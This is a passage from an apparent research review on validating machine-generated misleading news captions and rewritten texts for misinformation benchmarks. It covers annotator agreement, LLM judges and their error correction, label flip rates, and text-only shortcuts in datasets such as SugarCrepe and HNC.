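| Could appear in the news or on social media | 98.3% of 120 (0.854) | 91.7% of 120 (0.815) |
| Could appear as deceptive reporting, seen next to the original | 97.5% of 80 (0.853) | 87.5% of 80 (0.663) |
| Fits the kind of harm the creator wanted | 92.5% of 80 (0.732) | 86.3% of 80 (0.636) |
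| Fits the creator's plan | 93.8% of 80 (0.772) | 86.3% of 80 (0.643) |

The students' caption labels had a kappa of 0.877. The students split two to one on ten captions, which works out at 94% agreement between any two of them. That is slightly less than the 96% in the example with two students, where kappa was −0.02. Kappa is higher here because a third of the captions were harmless paraphrases, so the students used both answers often and chance agreement was only about 56%.

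The students judged that almost all the captions could appear in the news, so kappa again depends on very few rejections. A value of 0.854 results if all three students rejected the same two captions and one of them also rejected a third. If those seven rejections had been spread over seven different captions, kappa would have been −0.02.

The majority vote also doesn't show where the students disagreed. They disagreed on 10 captions and 26 pictures, and 32 of these 36 samples were subtly misleading. If the checked set contained equal numbers of each type, they disagreed on 40% of the subtle ones. Wu and colleagues attributed 33 of the 36 disagreements to real ambiguity, two to flaws in the generated pictures and one to a student's mistake.

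In one ambiguous case, the original caption describes a wolf pack on snow at Yellowstone National Park. In the new one, a "dangerous" pack has been spotted near popular hiking trails and threatens visitors. Some people thought this was misleading because nothing in the original puts the wolves near a trail. The opposing view was that Yellowstone is full of trails, so a pack in the park could reasonably imply danger. The new caption is plausible for that reason, but it still reports a sighting that the original doesn't mention. Asking whether a caption misleads is better than asking whether its tone changed, but people may still disagree about how much invented detail makes a caption misleading.

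Samples could pass the questions about intent more easily than it seems, because the students knew the creator's aim and plan when they judged whether a sample matched them. Many captions also fit an aim as broad as "psychological and emotional manipulation". A stricter test would have the students guess the aim from the caption alone.

We can't assume the 99.2% figure holds for MFC-Bench either, although the photographs come from the same source. For the samples behind that figure, GPT-4o was instructed to mislead, and a filter had already removed captions that were unclear, biased or about a named person. For MFC-Bench, GPT-4 was instructed only to reverse the sentiment of the captions.

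### Checking that the meaning survived

Some researchers instead need to check that a rewrite has kept the original meaning. In *Drifting Away from Truth*, Li, Wu and colleagues built DriftBench, a collection of 16,000 news samples, to test whether detectors still work when a model has reworded the text or redrawn the picture. Three graduate students compared 160 altered text-and-picture pairs with their originals, 40 for each of four kinds of change. They judged that the core meaning was the same in 98.6% of the variants of real news (Fleiss' kappa 0.872) and 96.6% of the variants of fake news (0.741).

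The students checked only the text that was supposed to stay faithful to the original, not the two categories in which GPT-4o invented a false story. Li and colleagues reason, correctly, that invented text has no original meaning to preserve. But these samples still carry the label "fake", and a reviewer could have checked whether the new story really differed from the event in the original report.

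A sentiment reversal has to change one thing and keep the rest, so it needs both kinds of check. Ochieng, Thieme and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Beyond Labels*, scored the two separately. They had GPT-4 reverse the sentiment of 1,547 WhatsApp messages from health groups for young people in Nairobi, who mix English, Swahili and local slang. GPT-4 wrote three versions of each message and then picked the best. Six annotators scored a sample of 50 on four questions, with 1 for yes and 0 for no:

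- Is the message fluent? The average was 0.89.
- Does it sound like something a person would write? 0.68.
- Is the sentiment clearly reversed? 0.79.
- Apart from the sentiment, is the meaning the same? 0.78.

On the question closest to the one in MFC-Bench, GPT-4 failed about a fifth of the time, even after choosing its own best attempt. The estimate is rough because it comes from only 50 messages, and the Wilson interval for the success rate is about 66% to 88%. Slang-filled chat is also harder to rewrite than an English news caption, so the 98% could still be right, but a success rate from one kind of text is a poor guide to the rate for another.

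A researcher who wants usable samples needs to know how many messages passed on all four questions, which separate averages don't show. Given the last two averages, between 57% and 78% of the ratings must have been favourable on both reversal and meaning. For all four questions, the possible range is 14% to 68%. The exact figure is easy to calculate from the individual scores.

Ochieng and colleagues also found that when GPT-4 made positive messages negative, it often made the tone too harsh or exaggerated. For example, it changed "Hahaha" to "This is not funny at all". Changes from negative to positive tended to be smoother, but about 77% of the messages went from positive to negative. A similar tendency in news captions would make the negative rewrites melodramatic, like the one about the rabbit.

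For misinformation data, though, the question about meaning is not enough, because a rewrite like the rabbit caption could get full marks and still be true. The rubric suits the study of sentiment, where the label is "positive" or "negative", but a dataset with the label "false" also needs a question about whether the new text contradicts the source.

### Reviewers who lean on a model

All these checks depend on reviewers making up their own minds. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested what happens when people see a model's answer first. They recruited 410 online annotators and registered their hypotheses in advance. In the main part of the experiment, annotators read 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about vaccines and community health, and marked which of 20 themes each contained. Five people read each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least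 three chose it.

When annotators worked without suggestions, their majority choices overlapped with GPT-4's by 40%. When other annotators saw GPT-4's choices first, the overlap was 81% to 87%, depending on how the screen presented them. GPT-4's F1 score was 0.47 against the unaided majority and 0.79 against the annotators who had seen its suggestions, although its answers were the same. The suggestions didn't save time, but annotators who saw them felt more confident.

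People who see the same suggestion will also tend to agree with each other, so their agreement score (kappa) may mostly reflect how persuasive the suggestion was. MFC-Bench doesn't mention showing its students a model's verdict, but they presumably knew that every sample was meant to be a successful manipulation. The shuffled paraphrases in DeceptionDecoded keep annotators from knowing this about a sample in advance.

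Some of the shift may have been an improvement. Themes in a conversation are a matter of interpretation, and a suggestion can help people notice something they missed. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels what a text reveals about its speaker, a model identified several cases that annotators had overlooked, such as an Italian remark that a dish "doesn't look vegetarian". The project reveals the model's answer only after the annotators have given theirs, and an expert then reviews the disagreements. The same order would work for captions and would record what people thought before the model influenced them.

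Researchers cannot control whether paid reviewers working at home use a language model to write their answers. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected written answers from online workers. Forty-four of the 100 had noticed answers written by a language model. The figure was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, which suggests that less experienced researchers miss some cases. Six of the 44 kept such answers in their data without special treatment. Nine of the 155 respondents admitted to using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

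That survey covered written answers, where the most common signs of AI use were an AI-like style and unusually fast completion. If a worker asks a chatbot whether a caption is misleading and then clicks "yes", there is no writing style to recognise. Warnings and disabled copying may discourage this, but Velutharambath and colleagues consider the existing safeguards easy to get around.

Even honest online workers may not be the best choice for checking samples. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) had 165 of them repeat labelling tasks from published studies, with copying and pasting disabled. The workers agreed with trained human coders less than language models did, and they disagreed more on ambiguous texts. Subtly misleading captions are ambiguous, so a team that can't afford trained reviewers has some reason to consider using a model rather than online workers.

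## Can another model do the checking?

At half a minute per sample, one person would need about two working years to read all 441,423 samples in MDSM. Researchers therefore often use a judge model to classify whether each text was successfully manipulated. DGM4's final sentiment check was an early example. A judge model costs little per caption, but its classifications are useful only if they match those of careful people or differ from them in a measurable way.

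### Counting flipped labels

Researchers usually summarise such a check with the label flip rate (LFR), the share of rewritten texts whose correct label really changed. For N texts,

LFR = (1/N) Σ 1(y′ₖ ≠ yₖ),

where yₖ is the label of source text k, y′ₖ is the label of its rewrite, and 1(…) equals 1 if the two differ and 0 if they don't. If 100 captions start out positive and 80 of them are negative after the rewrite, the rate is 80%.

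The source text normally comes with a label from the dataset, but the rewrite is new and has no label yet. A researcher who asked for a negative caption could record "negative", but then the rate would be 100% whatever the generator wrote. If a judge model supplies the label instead, its mistakes affect the rate.

There are also two ways to count a flip. *DISCO* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022) reports a strict rate, which counts only changes to the intended label, and a soft rate, which counts any change of label. The two rates are the same when the only labels are "positive" and "negative". They can differ in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral).

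The Harrow Bay rewrite with jeers contradicts the source caption, while the one about years of delay is neutral. A misinformation dataset needs contradictions, so a soft rate would count too many captions as successes.

### Fifteen judges and 90 readers

In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested how much the flip rate depends on the judge. Five generator models, three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and two of Meta's Llama 3, edited texts to change their labels. The texts came from AG News (news items sorted into four topics), SST2 (positive and negative film reviews) and SNLI (sentence pairs for natural language inference). In one review, a film that "allows us to hope" for a director's great career became one that "dashes any hope" of it.

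Each generator used two prompting methods, FIZLE and FLARE. In FIZLE, the model picks out the key words, then uses them to guide its edit. In FLARE, it names the underlying features of the text, finds the words that express them, and changes as few of those words as possible.

Fifteen models served as judges, seven for each generator. Some judged their own rewrites, and some came from the same family as the generator. Others were "distilled" models, which had the same size and architecture as the generator but had learned from the output of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. The remaining judges were independent of the generator. BERT and RoBERTa, two small models, had been fine-tuned (trained further) on the dataset, while Phi4-14B and Mistral-Large had not.

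For comparison, 90 native English speakers chose labels for 45 rewrites from each combination of generator, method and dataset. Their agreement was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.55. Wang and colleagues say that at least two people judged each text, but 90 people with 15 texts each would make only 1,350 judgements, an average of one for each of the 1,350 texts.

Independent judges without fine-tuning came closest to people. For each type of judge, Wang and colleagues divided the number of times it was the best match for people's flip rate by the number of times it was the worst. The ratio was 2.17 for independent judges without fine-tuning, 0.83 for distilled judges and 0.54 for fine-tuned ones. But even the best judges differed from people's rate by an average of 22.78 percentage points.

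A model's skill at the original task was a poor guide to how well it judged rewrites. BERT scored highest of all the judges on unaltered AG News items (an F1 of 95, against 79 for Qwen2.5-7B). But when Qwen2.5-7B rewrote such items with FIZLE, people accepted 80% of the flips and BERT accepted only 31%. A classifier trained on ordinary news has seen few items that are halfway between two topics, as clumsy rewrites often are. In one, Llama3-70B tried to turn a baseball report into business news by writing that the pitcher Randy Johnson struck out 14 "deals" in the stock market.

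### Judges accept too many sentiment flips

The sentiment results are the most relevant to rewritten captions. When Qwen2.5-7B reversed the sentiment of film reviews with FIZLE, people accepted 62% of the reversals, while the same model acting as judge accepted about 86%. The human rate comes from only 45 reviews, but its 95% interval, about 48% to 75%, is still below the model's rate.

The published differences are people's rate minus the judge's, although the paper describes them the other way round. People accepted 100% of the SNLI flips, so the judge's rate minus theirs could not be positive, yet the published SNLI differences are. The raw rates in the appendix confirm this. For these reviews, people's rate of 62.22 minus the judge's 85.80 gives the published figure of −23.58.

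The table shows the rates for film reviews rewritten with FIZLE. The judges' rates are for the full set of rewrites.

| Generator | Accepted by people | Accepted by the generator itself | Accepted by Mistral-Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.2% | 85.8% | 84.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 57.8% | 86.4% | 86.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 66.7% | 88.8% | 84.8% |
| Llama3-8B | 46.7% | 70.2% | 67.8% |
| Llama3-70B | 42.2% | 85.6% | 73.6% |

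An independent judge is closer to people in every row, but by at most four points except in the last row. Replacing the judge would therefore make little difference to a dataset of reversed sentiments. Across all ten cases, including the FLARE rewrites, the generator accepted more of its own flips than people did in nine.

Some judges caught few of the bad rewrites. People rejected 17 of the 45 reviews by Qwen2.5-7B. Phi4-14B rejected only 3 of the 45, so it caught at most 3 of those 17. A team that kept every review Phi4-14B passed would have had 42 reviews, including at least 14 that people rejected.

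All this assumes that people labelled the texts correctly, and they may not have. Someone choosing at random between the two labels would register a flip half the time, and people's rates for film reviews averaged 58%. It would also be odd if Llama3-70B, the largest generator, really failed to reverse more than half of its reviews. The instructions may also have confused participants, since they called the texts "explanations" and described the study as research into how people simulate a model's behaviour.

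The human judgments on SNLI look too generous. People saw a changed label in all 450 rewrites, whereas DISCO's annotators saw one in only 88% of the edits that other people had written for the same kind of task. Wang and colleagues suggest that participants relied on conspicuous inserted words, while the models took the whole text into account. That could explain why the models accepted fewer label changes than people did on SNLI, but the models accepted more on film reviews. The study is good evidence that model judges and ordinary readers disagree, but weaker evidence about which of them is wrong.

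### Correcting a judge with a small human sample

Researchers can still use an inaccurate judge if they know how often it errs in each direction. Its sensitivity is the share of good rewrites that it passes, and its specificity is the share of bad rewrites that it rejects. If θ is the true share of good rewrites, then

pass rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

The first term covers good rewrites that the judge rightly passes, and the second covers bad ones that it wrongly passes. Solving for θ gives

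θ = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and it is a standard way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to judge models in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. In one of their examples, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 passes 30% of texts. The corrected share of good texts is zero, because the judge would pass 30% even if every text were bad. The same judge overstates the share of good texts when the true share is below 75% and understates it when the true share is above 75%.

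Here is an illustrative example with invented numbers. A team has 1,200 rewritten captions, and people read 200 of them at random. They find 150 good and 50 bad. The judge passes 144 of the good ones, a sensitivity of 0.96, and rejects 30 of the bad ones, a specificity of 0.60. It passes 84% of the other 1,000 captions. The corrected share is

θ = (0.84 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.96 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.44 / 0.56 ≈ 79%.

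The 95% margin of error is about 8 points either way, since the team has only estimates of the judge's sensitivity and specificity. That is worse than ignoring the judge, because the 200 hand-checked captions alone give 75%, plus or minus 6 points. The formula uses those captions only to estimate the judge's error rates and leaves out the fact that three quarters of them were good.

This is an advantage if the hand-checked sample isn't random. A team might deliberately add bad captions to it to measure specificity more precisely. The share of good captions in the sample would then be a poor estimate of the share in the rest. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works in such cases, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets.

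For a random sample, prediction-powered inference usually gives a narrower interval. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, designed it to combine a few trusted labels with many machine predictions, without any assumptions about the model that makes the predictions. For the captions, one version of the estimate is

θ = people's pass rate + λ × (judge's pass rate on unread captions − judge's pass rate on read captions).

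In the example, the judge passed 82% of the captions that people read and 84% of those they didn't, so the unread ones look slightly better. λ controls how much weight this difference gets. With λ = 1, the estimate is 77%. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the judge is biased. But an inaccurate judge can make the interval wider than it would be with human labels alone, so *PPI++* (2023) chooses λ based on how good the predictions are. In the example, the best λ is about 0.6, which gives 76%, plus or minus 5 points. A thousand verdicts from this mediocre judge narrow the margin by only one point.

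The older correction also works poorly when the judge is too weak. It divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J, which is zero for a judge that passes good and bad texts at the same rate. When J is close to zero, the division magnifies any error in the estimates.

Fiedler (2026) found in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that J can vary greatly with the model whose output is judged. When Mistral Large marked answers to biology questions, J was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for those by Gemma 3 12B. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, using the same error rates for both models produced a confident result that favoured the wrong one. A team that has measured a judge's errors on GPT-4's captions therefore needs a new hand-checked sample when another model writes the captions.

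### Where automatic checks do well

In *DISCO*, Chen and colleagues got good results from an automatic filter in 2022. They had GPT-3, the predecessor of GPT-3.5, rewrite parts of the first sentence in inference pairs and produce far more candidates than they needed. Simple rules removed candidates that copied the prompt or relied on words like "not". A separate model, trained for inference, then checked how much the rewrite had raised the probability of the intended label:

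Δ = p(l′ | P′, H) − p(l′ | P, H),

where P is the original first sentence, P′ is its rewrite, H is the second sentence and l′ is the intended label. The filter kept rewrites with a large increase.

Three online workers then labelled each pair in a sample of 510 without seeing the originals. By the strict count, 83.1% of the automatic rewrites had the intended label, compared with 82.6% of edits written by people. But GPT-3 did worse on contradictions, which false captions require. It succeeded in 78.5% of its attempts to turn an entailment into a contradiction, compared with 86.4% for people. Another 19% of its attempts became neutral, like the caption about years of delay. Chen and colleagues think GPT-3 tended to add details without contradicting anything.

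DISCO's filter was a model trained on the task, the type of judge that matched people worst in *Truth or Twist?*. These results are compatible because a strict judge may reject many good rewrites, and so badly underestimate the flip rate, but still be a useful filter, since the rewrites it keeps can be excellent. For sentiment, unfortunately, the judges in *Truth or Twist?* were too lenient, so using them as filters would let bad rewrites through.

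A more recent method, iFlip, uses a classifier to check each rewrite (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026, *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*). If the classifier doesn't assign the intended label, the generator gets feedback, such as a written comment, and tries again until it succeeds or reaches a fixed number of rounds. On average, iFlip's flip rate was 78.8% higher in relative terms than that of three earlier methods, and its rewrites were only about 5% less similar to the originals. Some versions reached a 100% flip rate on film reviews.

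iFlip counts changes in a model's prediction, so that 100% means the classifier changed its answer every time, whether or not people would agree with the new answer. Repeated attempts also give the generator more chances to get a bad rewrite past the classifier. Suppose a classifier wrongly accepts 20% of bad rewrites. If a generator produces five bad ones in a row and the classifier's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. In a test with only three participants and ten news items, people preferred iFlip's rewrites to those of two earlier methods. A team that uses such a loop should have people check the final captions, or at least use a model that played no part in the loop.

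Models do better when the question is narrow and has a definite answer. *Auto-Comp* (Sbrolli, Matteucci and Yamasaki, 2026) generates pictures from simple specifications, such as a monitor to the left of a bicycle. One program checks that each picture contains the right number of the right objects. Then a model that reads images answers questions like "What color is the monitor?" from a fixed list of colours. In a study of 400 images, these checks agreed with the majority vote of four graduate-level evaluators on 94% to 98% of images, depending on the task. The specification fixes the correct answer in advance, so the model only has to read it off the picture. Judging whether a news caption is false is much harder, and the agreement found here doesn't carry over to that task.

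Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026), in *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*, used two models to filter generated images. Each model scored every image from 1 to 10 against the description used to produce it, and the team kept a pair of images only if both models gave both images at least 8. A trained evaluator then scored 900 images, half of which the filter had accepted, and disagreed with the filter's decision on 14.1% (weighted kappa 0.778). Based on the published totals, the evaluator judged roughly 12% of the accepted images bad and 16% of the rejected ones good. Checking rejected images as well as accepted ones is good practice because it reveals both kinds of error.

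In the same study, how well a model judged depended heavily on the question. In the final test, a judge sees an unusual picture that fits the prompt and a more typical one that gets a detail wrong, and has to score the first higher. People chose correctly in 82% to 91% of cases, depending on the subject. GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship in 2025, did so in only 51% to 56%. Newer models may do better, but a judge of news captions could have the same weakness, because a false caption can describe a more typical scene than the true one.

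### A judge that was never asked about truth

The judge models discussed so far were at least used to assess what the researchers needed to check. *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen when a judge model assesses something else. The researchers had four models, including GPT-4o, write misleading stories about recent events in areas such as health and elections. One type of prompt was an explicit request for a confident false story. GPT-4o-mini then estimated how credible each text would seem to an average reader, on a scale from 0 to 1, and whether people would share it. The researchers kept the 8,201 of 10,794 texts that scored at least 0.6 and were judged likely to spread.

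The team then audited 150 of the accepted texts for accuracy. Of these, 114 were true, 28 were impossible to verify, 8 were misleading and none was verifiably false. The 95% interval for the share of false texts runs from 0% to 2.5%, and at the upper end about 200 of the 8,201 texts would be false. All eight misleading texts contained a made-up statistic from the prompt. The two auditors often disagreed about whether a text was true or unverifiable (kappa = 0.151), but they agreed completely about which ones were problematic.

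Labelling all 8,201 texts "misinformation" would have been wrong for most of them, even though the generators had been asked to mislead and a judge had approved every text. The judge's instructions didn't mention accuracy, and a generator could easily write a credible text by telling a true story. The judge also wasn't especially good at predicting credibility. On a five-point scale, people gave accepted texts an average trust rating of 3.24 and rejected ones 2.95.

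Kanaan and colleagues recognised the problem and built a separate set of 196 false notices for their main experiments. Each notice came from a fictional organisation and had a legitimate counterpart, so the team knew in advance that it was false. The judge would have removed many notices the team needed. It accepted none of 400 candidates about consumer finance and one of 400 about disaster relief, and the team kept notices on both topics regardless of its verdict.

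Caption writers could do something similar by choosing the false detail before the generator starts. If a team decides that the residents of Harrow Bay will jeer, the judge only has to check whether the new caption describes them as jeering, not whether it is misleading. That is almost as narrow a task as checking the colour of a monitor. People would still need to read a sample of captions, including some rejected ones, to measure how often the judge makes mistakes.

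## Can the altered caption be spotted by its style alone?

A test can be bad even if every altered caption in it is false. In the sentiment part of *MFC-Bench*, for instance, the true captions came from news organisations and GPT-4 wrote the altered ones. A detector could score well by recognising GPT-4's style, without working out whether anything in the caption is wrong. Machine-learning researchers call this a shortcut, meaning a cue that gives right answers on the test but has little to do with the skill the test should measure.

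### Who wrote the caption and whether it is true

Suppose a team collects 100 captions of each of the four kinds in this table, then tests a detector that flags every caption a model wrote and no others.

| Author | True content | Altered content |
|---|---|---|
| Person | A reporter writes that residents cheered the mayor. The detector accepts it, correctly. | A hoaxer writes that residents jeered. The detector accepts it, wrongly. |
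| Model | GPT-4 rewords the report and keeps the cheers. The detector flags it, wrongly. | GPT-4 turns the cheers into jeers. The detector flags it, correctly. |

If the test contains only the reporter's captions and GPT-4's false ones, the detector gets 200 out of 200. With all four kinds of caption, it gets 200 out of 400, or 50%, which is no better than chance.

Without the hoaxer's captions, nobody finds out that the detector misses lies that people write themselves, and leaving out the true rewordings hides the fact that it flags honest text polished with a chatbot.

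Researchers usually look for a shortcut with a text-only baseline, in which a model gets the captions without the images. If the task needs the photograph, the model should score close to chance. A higher score may mean that the captions' style gives the answer away, but the model might instead be using facts from its training, such as where Justin Trudeau was that day. For news, that is a legitimate way to catch a false caption. Most research on caption shortcuts uses everyday photographs of unnamed people, which are easier to study because a model has far fewer facts about them to draw on.

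### SugarCrepe and its filter

*SUGARCREPE* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tests whether models are sensitive to how the words in a caption fit together. A model is given a photograph and has to choose between the right caption and a hard negative, a wrong caption that differs from it only slightly. Older benchmarks produced hard negatives by rule, for example by swapping two words, which led to captions like "The grass is eating the horse."

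The altered captions in the older benchmarks can often be spotted without the picture. Hsieh and colleagues tested a grammar checker and Vera, a text-only model that rates how plausible a statement is, on these benchmarks. On nine of ten tasks, these two text-only models outperformed 17 versions of CLIP, a type of model that scores how well a picture and a text match, by choosing the caption with the higher rating.

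The team built their own benchmark, SugarCrepe, from photographs and human-written captions in COCO, a large public collection, and had ChatGPT write the hard negatives. They gave it worked examples and told it to write fluent, logical sentences. ChatGPT replaced an object, an attribute or a relation, swapped two objects or attributes, or added a new object or attribute. People then compared the results with the photographs and removed captions that were still true. For example, changing "child" to "girl" in "a man and a child" may leave the caption true.

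Finally, the team balanced the benchmark against the two text-only models. For each item and each model M, it calculated the gap

g = M(true caption) − M(false caption),

which is positive when the model prefers the true caption. It placed the items on a grid with Vera's gap on one axis and the grammar checker's on the other, and paired each cell with the one directly opposite across the centre. If one cell had 30 items and the opposite cell had 10, the team kept 10 from each. For every item in which both models leaned towards the true caption, there was now one in which they leaned equally far towards the false one. On the 7,512 remaining items, both models scored 49% to 50% on every kind of change, while people scored 97% to 100%.

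Hsieh and colleagues also used SugarCrepe to recheck a popular method of training CLIP models on rule-made hard negatives. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the method raised accuracy from 77.1% to 94.5% on a test with replacements made by the same rules, but only from 84.8% to 88.3% on SugarCrepe's replacements. Most of the larger gain apparently came from learning what rule-made captions look like.

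### Length and likelihood

Two years later, *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar* (Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues, 2025) audited 17 such benchmarks and found that text-only models could beat SugarCrepe after all.

Their simplest attack used Llama 2, a language model from Meta. A language model can estimate how probable each token (a word or part of a word) is, given the tokens before it. For a caption C with tokens c₁ to cₙ, the log-likelihood is

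log P(C) = Σ log P(cᵢ | c₁, …, cᵢ₋₁).

The attack picks the caption with the higher total log-probability. Since a probability can't exceed 1, its logarithm is never positive, so each extra token either lowers the total or leaves it unchanged. The total therefore favours short captions. Dividing it by the number of tokens, n, gives an average that measures how natural the wording is with much less influence from length.

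One of ChatGPT's hard negatives adds "and a trash can" to "A red fire hydrant on a city sidewalk." Suppose, with invented numbers, that the eight original words have an average score of −3 and the four new ones −2. The true caption then totals −24 and the false one −32, so choosing the higher total selects the true caption. The true caption averages −3 per word and the false one about −2.7, so choosing the higher average selects the false caption.

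The real results follow this pattern. When ChatGPT had added an object, choosing by the total found the true caption 92.0% of the time, and choosing by the average found it only 16.3% of the time. A score that far below chance also indicates a shortcut, because reversing the rule gives nearly 84%.

Udandarao and colleagues also trained a captioning model, BlindCap, on captioned pictures from the web and then tested it without pictures. They fine-tuned one version on COCO captions. The table compares these models with a small version of CLIP that was given the pictures. All figures are percentages, and chance is 50%.

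| ChatGPT's change | CLIP, with image | Llama 2, total | BlindCap | BlindCap, tuned on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added attribute | 68.2 | 93.6 | 99.1 | 99.3 |
| Added object | 77.2 | 92.0 | 97.5 | 97.8 |
| Replaced attribute | 80.0 | 59.0 | 70.8 | 74.0 |
| Replaced relation | 69.2 | 67.4 | 75.6 | 81.6 |
| Replaced object | 90.9 | 46.3 | 58.5 | 71.6 |
| Swapped attributes | 64.0 | 69.5 | 77.6 | 78.4 |
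| Swapped objects | 61.4 | 68.7 | 74.0 | 74.4 |
| Average | 72.9 | 70.9 | 79.0 | 82.4 |

Much of the problem comes from captions with added objects or attributes. Without them, the untuned BlindCap averages 71.3% and CLIP 73.1%, so seeing the photograph gives CLIP a small advantage. BlindCap fine-tuned on COCO still leads with 76.0%, partly because it learned to recognise the style of COCO's annotators, who wrote all the true captions. On replaced objects, though, CLIP is far ahead of every text-only model, so that part of the benchmark seems to test what it should.

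There is less evidence on the other benchmarks. The audit measured the likelihood gap on 12 of the 17 and found the largest imbalances on six, including SugarCrepe, but it reports full text-only accuracies for only three. On VL-CheckList, the best text-only model scored 79.2%, compared with 71.6% for CLIP. On VALSE, the best text-only model beat CLIP by only 1.4 points.

### Why the filter didn't hold

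On SugarCrepe, the grammar checker that Hsieh and colleagues had used as a filter averaged 52.7% in the audit, so the filter had worked as designed. But two other models from the same family, trained for different language tasks, averaged 67.8% and 68.5%, and Flan-T5-XL, a larger text-only model, reached 79.5%. The difference was greatest when ChatGPT had added an object. On those captions, the grammar checker scored 46.2% and the other three models scored between 88.5% and 97.2%.

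Balancing removes only the cues that the filter models respond to. A longer caption can be just as grammatical and plausible as a short one, so the score gaps can be perfectly balanced while the true caption is still the shorter one in almost every such item. Udandarao and colleagues describe the mistake as relying on a single model, but SugarCrepe used two, and neither removed the length cue.

### Shortcuts that don't come from a model's prose

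ChatGPT's style does not explain all of this. For *HNC*, Dönmez, Tilli and colleagues (2023) made true and false captions from the same templates, such as "The [object] is [attribute]", so the two did not differ in authorship. The facts came from scene graphs, which list the objects in a picture with their attributes and relations. To measure how well the wording alone revealed which captions were false, the team trained BERT on the captions without the pictures.

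At first, BERT got about 70% right. The software filled the gaps with anything else in the picture, which produced captions like "the table is sleeping". Allowing only words that also occur together elsewhere in the data reduced BERT's accuracy to about 66%. Most true captions about position used "to the left of" or "to the right of", but the software chose all relations equally often for the false ones, so a rare relation was also a sign of a false caption. Matching the frequencies reduced accuracy to about 58%, and stricter rules about which words could go together reduced it to 57%.

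The score for captions about numbers stayed at 65.5%, perhaps because most living rooms have one sofa, so a caption that mentions four is probably wrong. Dönmez and colleagues also had students write a separate test set by hand, and BERT scored 53.1% on it.

Reversed news captions could have the same frequency problem. Most of the reversals in Ochieng and colleagues' Nairobi chat messages went from positive to negative. If a caption dataset had a similar imbalance and its true captions were mostly positive, a detector could do quite well by flagging negative ones, however human they sounded. A dataset builder can prevent this by reversing equal numbers in each direction and checking that the true captions have the same mix of tones as the altered ones.

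A low text-only score doesn't show that the labels are right. Dönmez and colleagues compared a cleaned version of their data with one that still contained many "false" captions that were actually true of the picture. BERT scored 57.6% on the cleaned version and 57.4% on the other. A dataset with random labels would pass a text-only test perfectly, so people still have to compare the captions with the facts.

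### Detectors that flag honest text

Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) measured how this kind of shortcut affects truthful writing in whole news articles. In *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, they trained ten detectors on true articles by people and fake articles by both people and ChatGPT, but no true articles by a model.

To make ChatGPT's fakes look natural, the team gave it the title and description of an existing fake article. The results were much closer to human-written fakes than those from a plain request, scoring about 72% on a similarity measure called MAUVE, compared with 1% to 3%. This made little difference to detection. On the larger of the two datasets, which consists of celebrity gossip, the detectors caught 98% to 100% of ChatGPT's fakes but only 56% to 78% of the human-written ones.

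Su and colleagues then had ChatGPT paraphrase true articles. The detectors had classified 80% to 93% of the human-written true articles as true, but only 24% to 58% of the paraphrases. The worst detector, a large version of RoBERTa, misclassified about three out of four paraphrases as fake.

This could not be seen in the overall scores. Half the articles in the original test were true and written by people, a quarter were fakes written by people, and a quarter were fakes written by ChatGPT. On that mix, a detector that flags all model prose and nothing else scores 75%. The ten detectors scored 82% to 88% on the gossip articles, only 7 to 13 points higher. On the smaller dataset, which contained political news, seven of the ten scored lower than such a detector would have.

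To find out which cues were responsible, the team compared features such as punctuation, word length and the number of opinion words. It then trained a simple statistical classifier with and without the features that separated ChatGPT's fakes from human ones. Without them, accuracy on ChatGPT's gossip fakes fell from 95.8% to 86.5%, and accuracy on human fakes rose from 47.3% to 53.9%. But removing the features also made the classifier worse at recognising true human articles, with accuracy falling from 77.1% to 71.5%.

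Adding the missing kind of article, paraphrases of true ones, worked much better. After manual filtering, the team had about 8,300 of these for its two datasets. In the gossip test, detectors trained with them accepted 89% to 95% of the paraphrased true articles and also caught 6 to 13 percentage points more of the human-written fakes. Presumably they had to learn something other than authorship. On political news, nine of the ten detectors caught more human-written fakes, and the tenth caught three fewer out of 97.

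The before-and-after comparison covers only human-written fakes and honest paraphrases. While accuracy on these improved, it may have fallen on human-written true articles or ChatGPT's fakes. The same model wrote the paraphrases and the fakes, so a detector trained this way could still mislabel honest text as fake if it came from a newer model with a different style.

*Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering* (2025) cites a study in which BERT-related detectors did better on GPT-written articles than on other fake news. This gives some support to the finding that model-written fakes are easier to catch, but it doesn't show that detectors also mistake true model-written text for fakes.

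### What a dataset builder can do

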